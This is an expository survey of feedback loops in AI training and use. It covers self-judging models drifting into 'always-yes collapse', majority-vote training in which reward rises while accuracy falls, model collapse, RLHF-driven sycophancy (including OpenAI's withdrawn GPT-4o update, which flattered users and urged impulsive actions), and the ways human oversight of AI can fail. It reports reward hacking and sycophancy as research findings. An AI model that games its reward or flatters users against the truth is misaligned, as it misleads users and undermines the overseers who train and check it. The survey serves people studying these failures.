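Training a judge can go wrong even when no policy is being trained with it. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a mathematical proof is valid. Early in training, such models tend to accept proofs, and accepting a proof takes fewer words than locating an error. A common training rule gives every response the same total weight, so each word of a 200-word acceptance counts ten times as much as each word of a 2,000-word rejection. This strengthens the tendency to accept. The reward also depended only on the final verdict, so a garbled explanation could earn it if the verdict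 happened to be right. Garbled text then became more common, and severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 training steps.

The researchers changed the weighting and added a second model that withheld the reward from garbled explanations. The largest verifier's accuracy then rose from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs that people had labelled. (Accepting every proof would have scored 59%.)

The researchers took their labels from other language models and kept a proof only if five judgements from three models all agreed. People then checked samples of these verdicts. The researchers discarded 12 of the 30 groups of proofs they audited because the models' verdicts differed too often from the human ones, so unanimous agreement among the models was not reliable without the human check.

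### One model that both answers and judges

A developer can do without a separate judge by having the model being trained judge its own answers. The model writes an answer, then rereads it alongside a checklist item and outputs yes or no. These verdicts become its reward. Because the same model does both jobs, each training update changes both how it answers and how it judges.

In the formula above, s = 0.6, g = 0.9 and b = 0.3 give an average score of 0.66. If the model improves until 70% of its answers are good, the score rises to 0.72. If it instead becomes more lenient and approves 50% of its bad answers rather than 30%, the score rises to 0.74, although the answers are no better. Leniency also narrows the gap g − b from 0.6 to 0.4, so later improvements raise the score by less. Once the model approves every answer, the score is perfect but the gap is zero, so the policy gets no training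 signal.

Dash and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse* and give two causes. One is shared biases. A model is likely to be overconfident about the answers it produces most easily, so it is worst at judging its own answers, which are the ones it has to judge. The other is shared parameters, because an update can raise the reward as well by making the model more lenient as by improving its answers.

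Their experiments with different judges, all starting from the same model, help to separate the two:

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Exact rule checks | 200 | 87.2% |
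| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |

The frozen copy has the starting model's biases, but training can't change it. The policy trained on its verdicts neither improved nor collapsed. This suggests that a self-judge is useless when it shares the policy's biases and becomes harmful when it also shares the policy's parameters. This conclusion is tentative because the runs differ in length.

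The safeguards address both causes. The model also trains as a judge on *gold* examples, whose correct labels are known, and on *replay* examples from its current answers. A penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on items from answers that failed the checklist overall. With gold examples and the penalty, the score reached 74.8%. A weaker penalty raised it to 75.6%, probably because the stronger one also suppressed deserved approvals. Replay raised the score to 76.3%, and taking eight votes per item instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

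These runs lasted only a quarter as long as the one that fell to 55.1%, so they don't show whether the remedy would hold. The labels on replay examples also come from the model's own votes, so only the gold examples are fully an anchor. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are yes, and as unmet if at most 37.5% are. The three-point gain is also small compared with the eight to ten points from the separate judges, so self-judging seems most useful when no better judge is available.

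### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A model can also reward itself without explicitly judging its answers. In *majority voting*, the model answers a problem several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Some developers do this on the test questions themselves. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, notes that the method often helps at first, but that accuracy falls with longer training while the reward keeps rising. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

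The number of training problems seems to matter a lot. Ding cites a study by He and colleagues (2026) in which training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking, meaning that the reward rose without the work improving. With a single problem, majority voting makes the model more confident in the answer it already prefers, whether right or wrong. That doesn't explain why the model would come to give the same answer to problems with different answers, or why this would take many problems.

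Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters. In the simplest version of the model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the policy chooses + with probability p. With three samples per vote, the average push towards + is:

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose one problem has p = 0.6 and another has p = 0.4, and both depend on a shared parameter, such as a general preference for +. Their pushes on it are 0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If chance then moves both problems slightly towards +, to 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become 0.068 and −0.025. The shared parameter therefore moves further towards +, which amplifies the original shift.

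Confident problems have the opposite effect. If they start at 0.9 and 0.1 and both rise by 0.02, the pushes are 0.062 and −0.080, a net downward push that reverses the rise. The boundary between the two effects is at about 0.79 and 0.21, where the push is strongest.

Whether the model collapses therefore depends on whether it becomes confident on each problem before a disturbance in the shared parameter grows too large. The model becomes more confident on a problem through that problem's own parameters, and once it is confident enough, that problem stops amplifying the disturbance. These parameters receive a signal only when training reaches their problem, so with N problems they change at 1/N of the speed. The shared parameter receives a signal from every problem, and its disturbance grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With more problems, the model stays undecided for longer and the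 disturbance has more time to grow.

While the problems are undecided, the disturbance grows by a factor of e^Λ, where:

Λ = λ²NG

Here λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when Λ reached about 2.6, which means roughly thirteenfold growth. The critical number of problems is therefore about 2.6/(λ²G).

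For λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, G is about 0.51 and the formula gives a critical number just above 500. The simulations gave 536. Above the critical number, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the model's reward approached its maximum. Doubling λ should divide the critical number by four. In the simulations it fell slightly more than that, because stronger coupling also makes the initial disturbance larger. Batch size mattered much less. A sixteenfold increase multiplied the critical number by only 2.2.

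Ding then tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The network reads six digits and outputs whether the first three add up to more than the last three. An altered version processes each input twice, the second time with the halves swapped, and subtracts one result from the other, which cancels any general preference for one answer. This version never collapsed, even when its initial predictions were very uncertain.

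The subtraction also builds in the fact that swapping the halves reverses the answer, which might have helped by itself, so Ding's next step is stronger evidence. Ding added back an adjustable parameter that shifts every answer in the same direction, and left the coupling that protects against collapse essentially unchanged. Collapse returned and became more frequent as the added coupling grew. In the ordinary version of the network, collapse became more likely with more training problems and with a less certain starting model, as the theory predicts.

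The theory is much worse at predicting exactly when a network will collapse. Ding's best predictor ranked the runs well by risk, but with a 50% cutoff, its predictions were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. In one condition, the starting network seemed too confident for any disturbance to grow, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Part of the reason is that the coupling between problems changes during training. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the link to the threshold He and colleagues found is still a hypothesis.

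Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. The bonus stopped the network from giving everyone the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a balanced rule unrelated to the task. A developer who watched only for repeated answers would have missed this failure.

The Qwen Team may have seen a similar effect. When it took several training examples from the same recorded session, the examples shared a long opening text, and training quickly collapsed. Using one example per session fixed this. Shared text could link examples much as shared parameters link the problems Ding studied, though neither group tested this.

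### Training on earlier generations

A slower loop occurs when developers train a new model on text that an earlier one produced. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues described how such training degrades models, an effect they called *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first, and later the model loses most of its variety and confuses concepts. In one example, after nine generations of such training, a model given a text about church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

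The early losses come partly from sampling. If one sentence in 1,000 contains a particular phrase, and the next training set consists of 1,000 generated sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A model that learns only from that set will probably never produce the phrase.

This argument assumes that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that data usually accumulate, because nobody deletes the existing text when new text appears. They found that accumulation avoids collapse.

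A simple case shows why. Let each generation estimate an average from data with variance σ², and then produce n new values centred on its estimate. With replacement, every generation adds a new error of variance σ²/n, so the total after t generations is tσ²/n. With accumulation, generation t learns from all t batches. The newest batch is only 1/t of the data, so its error adds only 1/t² as much variance, and the total is:

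(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)σ²/n

This never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. After 100 generations, replacement makes the typical error 10 times that of the first generation, while accumulation makes it only 1.3 times as large.

Accumulation gives weaker protection against errors that are always in the same direction. Suppose every model's output is shifted by b from what the model learned, perhaps because developers sample its most likely answers too often. After 100 generations, the total shift is 99b with replacement and about 4.2b with accumulation. The shift under accumulation continues to grow with each further generation.

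The most alarming version of the original claim therefore looks unlikely now, although researchers still disagree about how much gradual loss to expect. Work in 2025 still studied pure replacement, as *Lost in Retraining* did, but mainly as an extreme case. Apparent cases of model collapse need careful interpretation. Around April 2026, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins so often that users noticed, and some commentators called it model collapse. The episode is weak evidence of collapse, because training by reward can also narrow a model's output without repeated training on generated text.

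Many developers now deliberately train on generated data, but filter it first. For one training stage, the Qwen Team had a model produce three candidate responses to each of 10,250 queries. An independent judge picked the best response, and the team dropped the query if that response scored too low, which left 7,094 queries. Such selection can make the next model better than the one that produced the data, but only if the judge can recognise quality that the generator doesn't reliably produce. A judge that shares the generator's biases would mostly select for them, as happens when a model judges its own outputs.

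### What anchored the systems that improved

A model can learn from its own earlier versions for a long time if something else determines which changes are improvements. *One-Way Policy Optimization for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. Developers often train a policy with a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from a *reference* model. If the verifier's feedback favours a word with strength A, and the policy's log-probability for that word exceeds the reference's by δ, the net push towards that word is roughly A − βδ. Once δ exceeds A/β, training pushes the policy back towards the reference, even though the feedback favours the word.

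In their method, the reference affects only the size of each update. If the policy already gives a favoured word twice the probability that the reference does, the update is half as large, and if it gives half the probability, the update is twice as large. The current policy periodically becomes the new reference, so the system is always compared with a recent version of itself. A verifier that checks solutions against correct answers sets the direction of every update, so an error in the reference can make learning faster or slower but can't reverse it. They report better results than several strong methods.

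An anchor can be a small part of the reward. The Qwen Team combined the judge's scores with exact rule checks in a ratio of nine to one, and credits the checks with limiting the self-praise. But the team also made the judge's instructions stricter and separated the prediction from the model's reasoning. It doesn't report the effect of each change separately, so we can't tell how much the checks contributed.

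There is a simple reason why a small anchor might be enough. Suppose a judge becomes more lenient by d in every round, and outside labels remove a share a of its total error. Then:

new error = (1 − a) × error + d

The error settles at d/a, where d is the error added each round and a is the fraction of the error that the anchor removes each round. If leniency grows by one percentage point per round, an anchor that removes 10% of the error holds it at 10 points, and one that removes 2% holds it at 50. With no anchor, the error grows without limit. This assumes that the outside labels cover the kinds of output where the judge is drifting. A policy may move to outputs that no rule checks, and then the anchor stops working even though its share of the reward hasn't changed.

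*Self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, has worked best in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, with the rules of each game determining the winner. The rules ensure that each game is scored correctly, but they don't guarantee that the players will stop cycling through the same strategies.

Outside games, a model can simulate the environment an agent trains in. The Qwen Team trained agents inside a simulator that had learned from more than ten million recorded interactions with real systems, and reports larger gains than from training in real environments alone. An agent can exploit a simulator's mistakes just as a policy exploits a judge's, so a high score inside the simulator would prove little. The agents' improvement on established benchmarks is stronger evidence.

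*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey from August 2026, sorts research into three stages by how many human-made constraints remain. In the first, agents adapt to one another. In the second, the tasks and feedback change along with the agents, and in the third, the improvement procedure changes too. The survey treats fixed tasks and feedback as limits on how far a system can improve, and lists evaluation and safety among the open problems.

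These goals conflict because fixed feedback is also what usually corrects the system. Suppose one model sets programming problems and another solves them. Running the code still catches many wrong solutions, but the problems may not be worth solving. If a third model judges the solutions and learns only from the other two, nothing outside the system corrects it, and all three can score well while the solutions get worse.

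## How do people and models change each other through repeated use?

People can supply the outside correction that a group of models lacks, but only if their own judgements don't drift with the models. People and a model could pull each other off course if the model learned a bias from people, people who used the model picked up that bias, and a developer trained the next model on data from those people.

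### How a small bias grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants that tested the first two links. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second per group and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. This small bias was strongest at the start.

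The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new groups, again half of them sad, the network answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time, so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

The amplification comes from noise in the answers. Suppose 53% of people call a hard-to-read group sad and 47% call it happy. A network trained to match their answers does best by always giving the more common answer, so it calls that group sad every time. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it called every group sad. When the labels were correct except for a 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

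Next, 50 new people did the task alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more trials in which they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed 33% of the answers that differed from the network's. More importantly, the share of "more sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that group, rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. It averaged 56.3% across all six blocks, 0.84 standard deviations above the baseline.

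### People learning from people

For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with 50 people who saw 100 of the original answers and then judged new groups themselves. These people answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 people then saw these answers, and their own judgments did not change significantly from their baseline (51.5% against 50.6%).

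The network's answers were more biased and more consistent than people's, and participants also knew that the answers came from an AI. The researchers helped separate these explanations by telling two further groups of 50 participants the wrong source for the answers.

| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" answers, first to last block | Answers changed after a disagreement |
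|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Person | No significant trend | 11% |

Both explanations seem to be right. The label alone almost tripled people's willingness to change their answers, and human answers labelled as AI were enough to produce a growing bias. So bias did not grow in the chain of people partly because participants gave less weight to other people's answers.

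### When the model is accurate

Learning from a model can also help. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and worked with three simple programs. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one was noisy but unbiased. People again gave their own estimates before seeing the program's.

With the biased program, people's estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone (an effect of 0.28 standard deviations). With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 (0.32 standard deviations). In follow-ups, one group of 50 people used only the biased program for five blocks, and another group of 50 used only the accurate one. The biased program produced a bias of 5.0 points, the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points, and both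 effects grew with use.

Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate program and a biased one influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. This is a problem for any plan that relies on users to discount a bad model, since they may not notice how much it has affected them.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. Participants chose which of six people, of different races and genders, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead chose him 28.4% of the time before and 27.3% afterwards. Participants made the second judgement soon after seeing the images, so the effect might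 fade. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these biases last.

We can roughly estimate the strength of the full loop by multiplying its two effects. In the face task, the network's bias was about five times that of the people it was trained on, and by the last block people had taken on about three quarters of the network's bias. The product is about 3.7, which is above 1, so a second network trained only on these people would probably start from more biased data than the first did.

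But the product depends heavily on the setting. In the dot task, people took on at most about a fifth of the program's bias, which would bring the product down to about 1. It also falls if some of the training data come from people who haven't used the model. If only a quarter of the data come from users, the product drops from 3.7 to 0.9, and the loop would no longer amplify the bias. Glickman and Sharot didn't test this last link, because they didn't retrain the network on the newly biased people.

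### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people with added authority and then learn them again, until a population settles on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

In their formal model, one AI and N − 1 users all estimate the same unknown number. Each gets a new noisy measurement at every step, and each also learns from the other side. The users don't talk to one another. Confidence here means one divided by the variance of a belief, and it adds up as follows:

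AI's confidence = its own evidence + λ₁ × the sum of the users' confidence

user's confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × the AI's confidence

λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. The mistake is that both sides treat the other's belief as independent evidence. When a user tells the AI something and the AI repeats it, the user counts it a second time.

Each user takes on a fraction λ₂ of any confidence that starts with the AI, and the AI takes back a fraction λ₁ of that from each user. One unit of confidence therefore returns to the AI as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this number is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence grows only in proportion to time. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the group keeps whatever belief the early ones supported. With 100 users, this lock-in occurs whenever λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed 0.1.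 If the number is below 1, everyone converges to the truth.

This threshold looks low because the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves, however many users it had. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, and the same may be true of a model that learns from millions of users.

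The group's final belief is also "false" only in a weak sense. The theorem shows that the group almost never settles on exactly the right number, but it could come very close. With 100 users, equal trust on both sides and a product of 1.1, the model's equations imply that the final belief is typically off by about 2% of the error in a single measurement. The error is this small because the early measurements come from many people, whose errors mostly cancel. The model is therefore better evidence that a loop creates unjustified certainty than that it creates large errors. Large errors would need another cause, such as a bias that most users share from the start.

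Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The people started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's opinions and the people updated their own. On each topic, opinions converged, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from one extreme to the other.

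The formal model doesn't explain why the groups moved to extreme opinions. A group that only recycled its own opinions should have stayed near its starting average, but on one topic, opinions started with an average near the middle and ended around 0.9. The shift probably came from GPT-4.1-Nano, through its leanings or the way it summarises. The simulated people also had little reason to resist, because no new evidence entered the discussion.

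### Did new versions narrow what users wrote?

Qiu and colleagues looked for lock-in among real people using WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with OpenAI models on a third-party site. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Two concepts are close if they share a small branch, and a set of messages is diverse if its concepts are usually far apart. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

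They predicted that diversity would start to fall faster whenever the site switched to a model version trained on newer human data. Three switches had enough data to test, and the prediction held for all three on the main measure. The paper describes "sudden but sustained drops", but the statistical test measures a change in slope, so it shows that the trend turned downwards at the switch, not that diversity fell immediately. Over the whole year, diversity on the main measure fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 ones.

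Several other explanations could account for the change in slope:

- **Different users.** People with narrower interests might have arrived after a switch. Qiu and colleagues checked this by following the most active 1% of users and comparing each person with themselves. Diversity fell on all six measures they tried, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07). The six measures also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.
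- **Automated use.** Some people used the site as a free way to run their own software. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that shared their opening text with more than 75 others, though smaller batches would have remained.
- **Outside events.** A change in the news or the school calendar could coincide with a switch. The site usually changed versions later than OpenAI released them, which makes publicity around a launch a less likely cause. But with only three dates, a single coincidence could matter a lot.
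- **A different product.** A new version might refuse more political questions or write better code, and users would then change what they ask.

The last explanation is the most serious. If it is right, the change would start on the switch date, persist and appear within individual users, so none of the checks rules it out. It could also be right even if the new version learned nothing from users. Qiu and colleagues assume that it did learn from them, and that the people whose data OpenAI used resembled those on WildChat. Researchers could test this by comparing versions trained with and without recent user data. At present, the result is modest evidence that models affect what people write about, and weaker evidence of a loop.

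### How preference training rewards agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human preferences increases this tendency. They study an idealised version of training with the usual penalty for departing from the starting model. This training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers.

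Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. If the multiplier averages 2 for answers that agree and 1 for answers that correct the user, the trained model will agree 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%, of the time. If the starting model had agreed 1% of the time, the same multipliers would raise this to about 2%. Training therefore adds most to sycophancy where the starting model's answers are split between agreeing with the user and correcting them.

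When training optimises only weakly for reward, a model agrees with users more often if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under the most common method of learning rewards from people's comparisons, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, so a few very one-sided comparisons can outweigh many mild ones. For example, suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. The average log-odds of choosing agreement is slightly negative, so the reward favours correction even though raters favoured agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

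Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. So whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts as well as the reward.

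One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user, just large enough to keep the rate of agreement where it started. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may believe the misconception in the question. If so, training on users' ratings, such as the hearts that Meta collected, would be riskier than training on independent annotators' judgements.

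Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, find that human preferences are a weaker cause than this account might suggest. They graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in the third, but ties were the most common result. Much of the preference for agreement concerned true claims, where a good answer should agree. More worryingly, when users made invalid moral claims or claims about their relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in the third collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so this difference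 fits the conjecture, although the collections differ in many other ways.

The same researchers found a larger effect that requires no training. They gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles described invented people, so the size of the effect on real users is uncertain. Still, an assistant that stores what a user believes and then agrees with it could reinforce that belief within days, long before anyone retrains the model.

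### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is an example of users' ratings affecting a deployed model. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

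Users' short-term reactions also affected the decision to release the model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because live tests with users had gone well. If ratings reward flattery during training, a live test that relies on similar reactions is unlikely to reveal it.

The GPT-4o update lasted only a few days, which was too short for the model to change its users and then learn from them. But the way people used ChatGPT had been changing for longer. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI as saying that people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT, which the company hadn't seen as much a year earlier. A training method that seemed adequate for one kind of use had become riskier as people began to use the model differently.

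### What agreeable answers do to people

A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues examined how sycophantic models affect people. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This is a relative difference, so if people affirmed 40% of actions, the models would affirm about 60%. The models did so even when the actions involved deception or harm. Sycophantic answers made participants less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with another person, yet participants preferred and trusted those answers more.

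This means users' ratings are unlikely to correct the harm, because a person who likes bad advice will rate it highly. In the GPT-4o episode, a developer trained on such ratings.

Evidence on longer use is harder to interpret. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week experiment with 981 participants by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Participants who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But they decided how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

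The studies cover different links:

| Evidence | People's judgements change a model | A model changes people | A developer retrains on the changed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot | Shown | Shown | Not tested |
| Qiu and colleagues, WildChat | Assumed | Suggestive | Assumed |
| Shapira and colleagues | Shown for reward models | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o update | Reported by OpenAI | Not tested | Not tested |
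| Cheng and colleagues | Not tested | Shown | Not tested |

None of these studies tests the whole feedback loop. A full test would have to let a model change people, train a second model on data from those people, and compare it with a model trained on data from similar people who hadn't used the first.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the songs, videos or posts that people see, are routinely retrained on users' reactions. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) explain in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that only recommended items receive feedback, so the system's choices determine what it can learn about people.

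Suppose a music service has two new songs. Listeners would like song A 10% of the time and song B 12% of the time. The service plays each song ten times and from then on always plays the one with the better record. There is a 28% chance that B gets no likes in its ten plays. If that happens and A gets at least one like, the service will never play B again. A million more plays of A will make the estimate for A very accurate but won't correct the mistake about B. This can happen even if listeners' tastes never change. If people also come to like what they hear often, the data will eventually seem to confirm the mistake.

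Playing some songs at random would prevent this error, but many proposed remedies have been tested little in a running feedback loop. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on fixed data without updating the model. They searched for remedies tested over repeated rounds or with live users, starting with 347 papers and ending with 24. They also cite simulations in which a remedy reduced bias at first but failed after more rounds of retraining. A remedy that works on fixed data may offer little protection once the system's recommendations start to shape the data.

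Simulations often predict that these loops narrow what people see and push their opinions apart. Field evidence is more mixed. Qiu and colleagues list randomised trials that found evidence of echo chambers and studies that found the opposite, with one study on both lists. They note that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion. In one of the largest field experiments, published in *Nature* in 2023, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of thousands of Facebook users around the 2020 US election. They found no measurable effect on political polarisation.

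This suggests that simulated users are too easy to influence, since real people also hear from friends, read other sources and already have firm opinions on politics. It doesn't refute the simulations, because a few months may be too short to undo years of exposure, and the experiment changed people's feeds without testing how the system learns from users.

Qiu and colleagues point out that language models may affect people differently from recommenders. A recommender adapts to each person separately, so it could make people more different from one another. Developers mostly train a language model on all its users together, which could make people more alike. Personal profiles and memory would make language models more like recommenders in this respect.

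### Groups of people and models

Whether people become more alike also depends on who else is in the group. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025), Shiiku and colleagues had people and AI agents repeatedly choose, rewrite and pass on short stories. AI-only groups produced the most varied stories at first, but over time the stories from mixed groups became more varied than theirs.

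A likely reason is that copies of one model share the same habits, so their stories drift in the same direction over many rounds. People have different habits and can keep introducing ideas that the model wouldn't. But a group of people and models that is more diverse than a group of models may still be less diverse than a group of people. Qiu and colleagues cite several studies in which people's work became more alike when they used language models. Stories also leave more room for diversity than factual questions do, because writers have no reason to agree on one story, whereas people who ask a model a factual question usually want a single answer.

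The result is also a reason to doubt the lock-in simulations, in which copies of the same small model played all 100 people. Such a population starts with less variety than a real one and has fewer ways to recover any variety it loses.

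## Does human oversight stay reliable when the overseer also adapts?

People who use a model can absorb its biases without noticing, and the people who supervise one often spend even more time with its output. An *overseer* is a person, or a system acting for a person, that monitors an AI system and can intervene. Months of mostly correct output can change how carefully a human overseer checks the system's work and how well they could do the task themselves, yet safety plans often treat the overseer as a fixed safeguard.

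### Oversight as a control loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It models oversight as a control loop, like a thermostat that keeps comparing the temperature with its setting. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, and decides whether to intervene. Any intervention changes what the system does, and the overseer sees the result in the next round.

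One example is a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, with three layers of oversight. In the *real-time* layer, a radiologist notices that the tool has flagged a healthy scan, judges that this could lead to needless treatment, and corrects the report. In the *systemic* layer, other staff look for trends across many scans and may have the tool retrained. The *compliance* layer enforces regulations and contracts. All three layers run the same loop of noticing, judging and correcting, but over different periods and with different powers to intervene.

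The loop can fail at any step. Information may never reach the overseer, or the overseer may miss it or misread it. An overseer who understands the problem may still lack the authority or time to fix it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar list of four requirements: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, self-control (which a tired overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. The last three can change as the overseer gains experience with the system. In the paper's workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective.

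### Approving and correcting

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes an overseer "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by what happens if the person does nothing. A process with a human *in* the loop can't produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, while a process with a human *on* the loop runs by default, and the person can stop or change it.

The same person can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a driver is in the loop for lane changes, which the car makes only if the driver confirms them, and on the loop for the route, which the car picks unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, but someone can adjust in advance how sensitive the brakes are, which Baum and Laux call *anticipatory* oversight. They also separate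 live monitoring from *asynchronous* review, such as a weekly audit, which can change only future decisions.

If a gatekeeper is absent, the work stops and somebody will notice, whereas if a person who can only correct is absent, the work continues and nothing looks wrong. But a gatekeeper who approves everything provides no more protection than having no overseer, and leaves a record that appears to show a careful check of every action. Required approval therefore guarantees that a person took part, but not that they examined what they approved.

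### Delay, noise and constant error

Suppose an overseer controls how much freedom an agent has, and the current setting is wrong by some amount. In each round, the overseer corrects a share a of the error they can see. With up-to-date information, a = 1 removes the error in one round. Now suppose the information is one round old:

new error = current error − a × previous error

If the error has been 1 for two rounds and a = 1, the following errors are 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and the cycle repeats forever because the overseer keeps correcting an error that has already changed. With a = 0.5, the errors are 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.125, and they die away. Longer delays require smaller corrections. For the errors to die away, a must be below 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, about 0.62 with two and about 0.15 with ten.

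Noise is another reason to make small corrections. Suppose each observation is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and there is no delay. Correcting the full apparent error each time leaves the setting wrong by about σ in every round. Correcting a tenth of it reduces this to about 0.23σ, because the random errors partly cancel, but removing 90% of a real error then takes 22 rounds.

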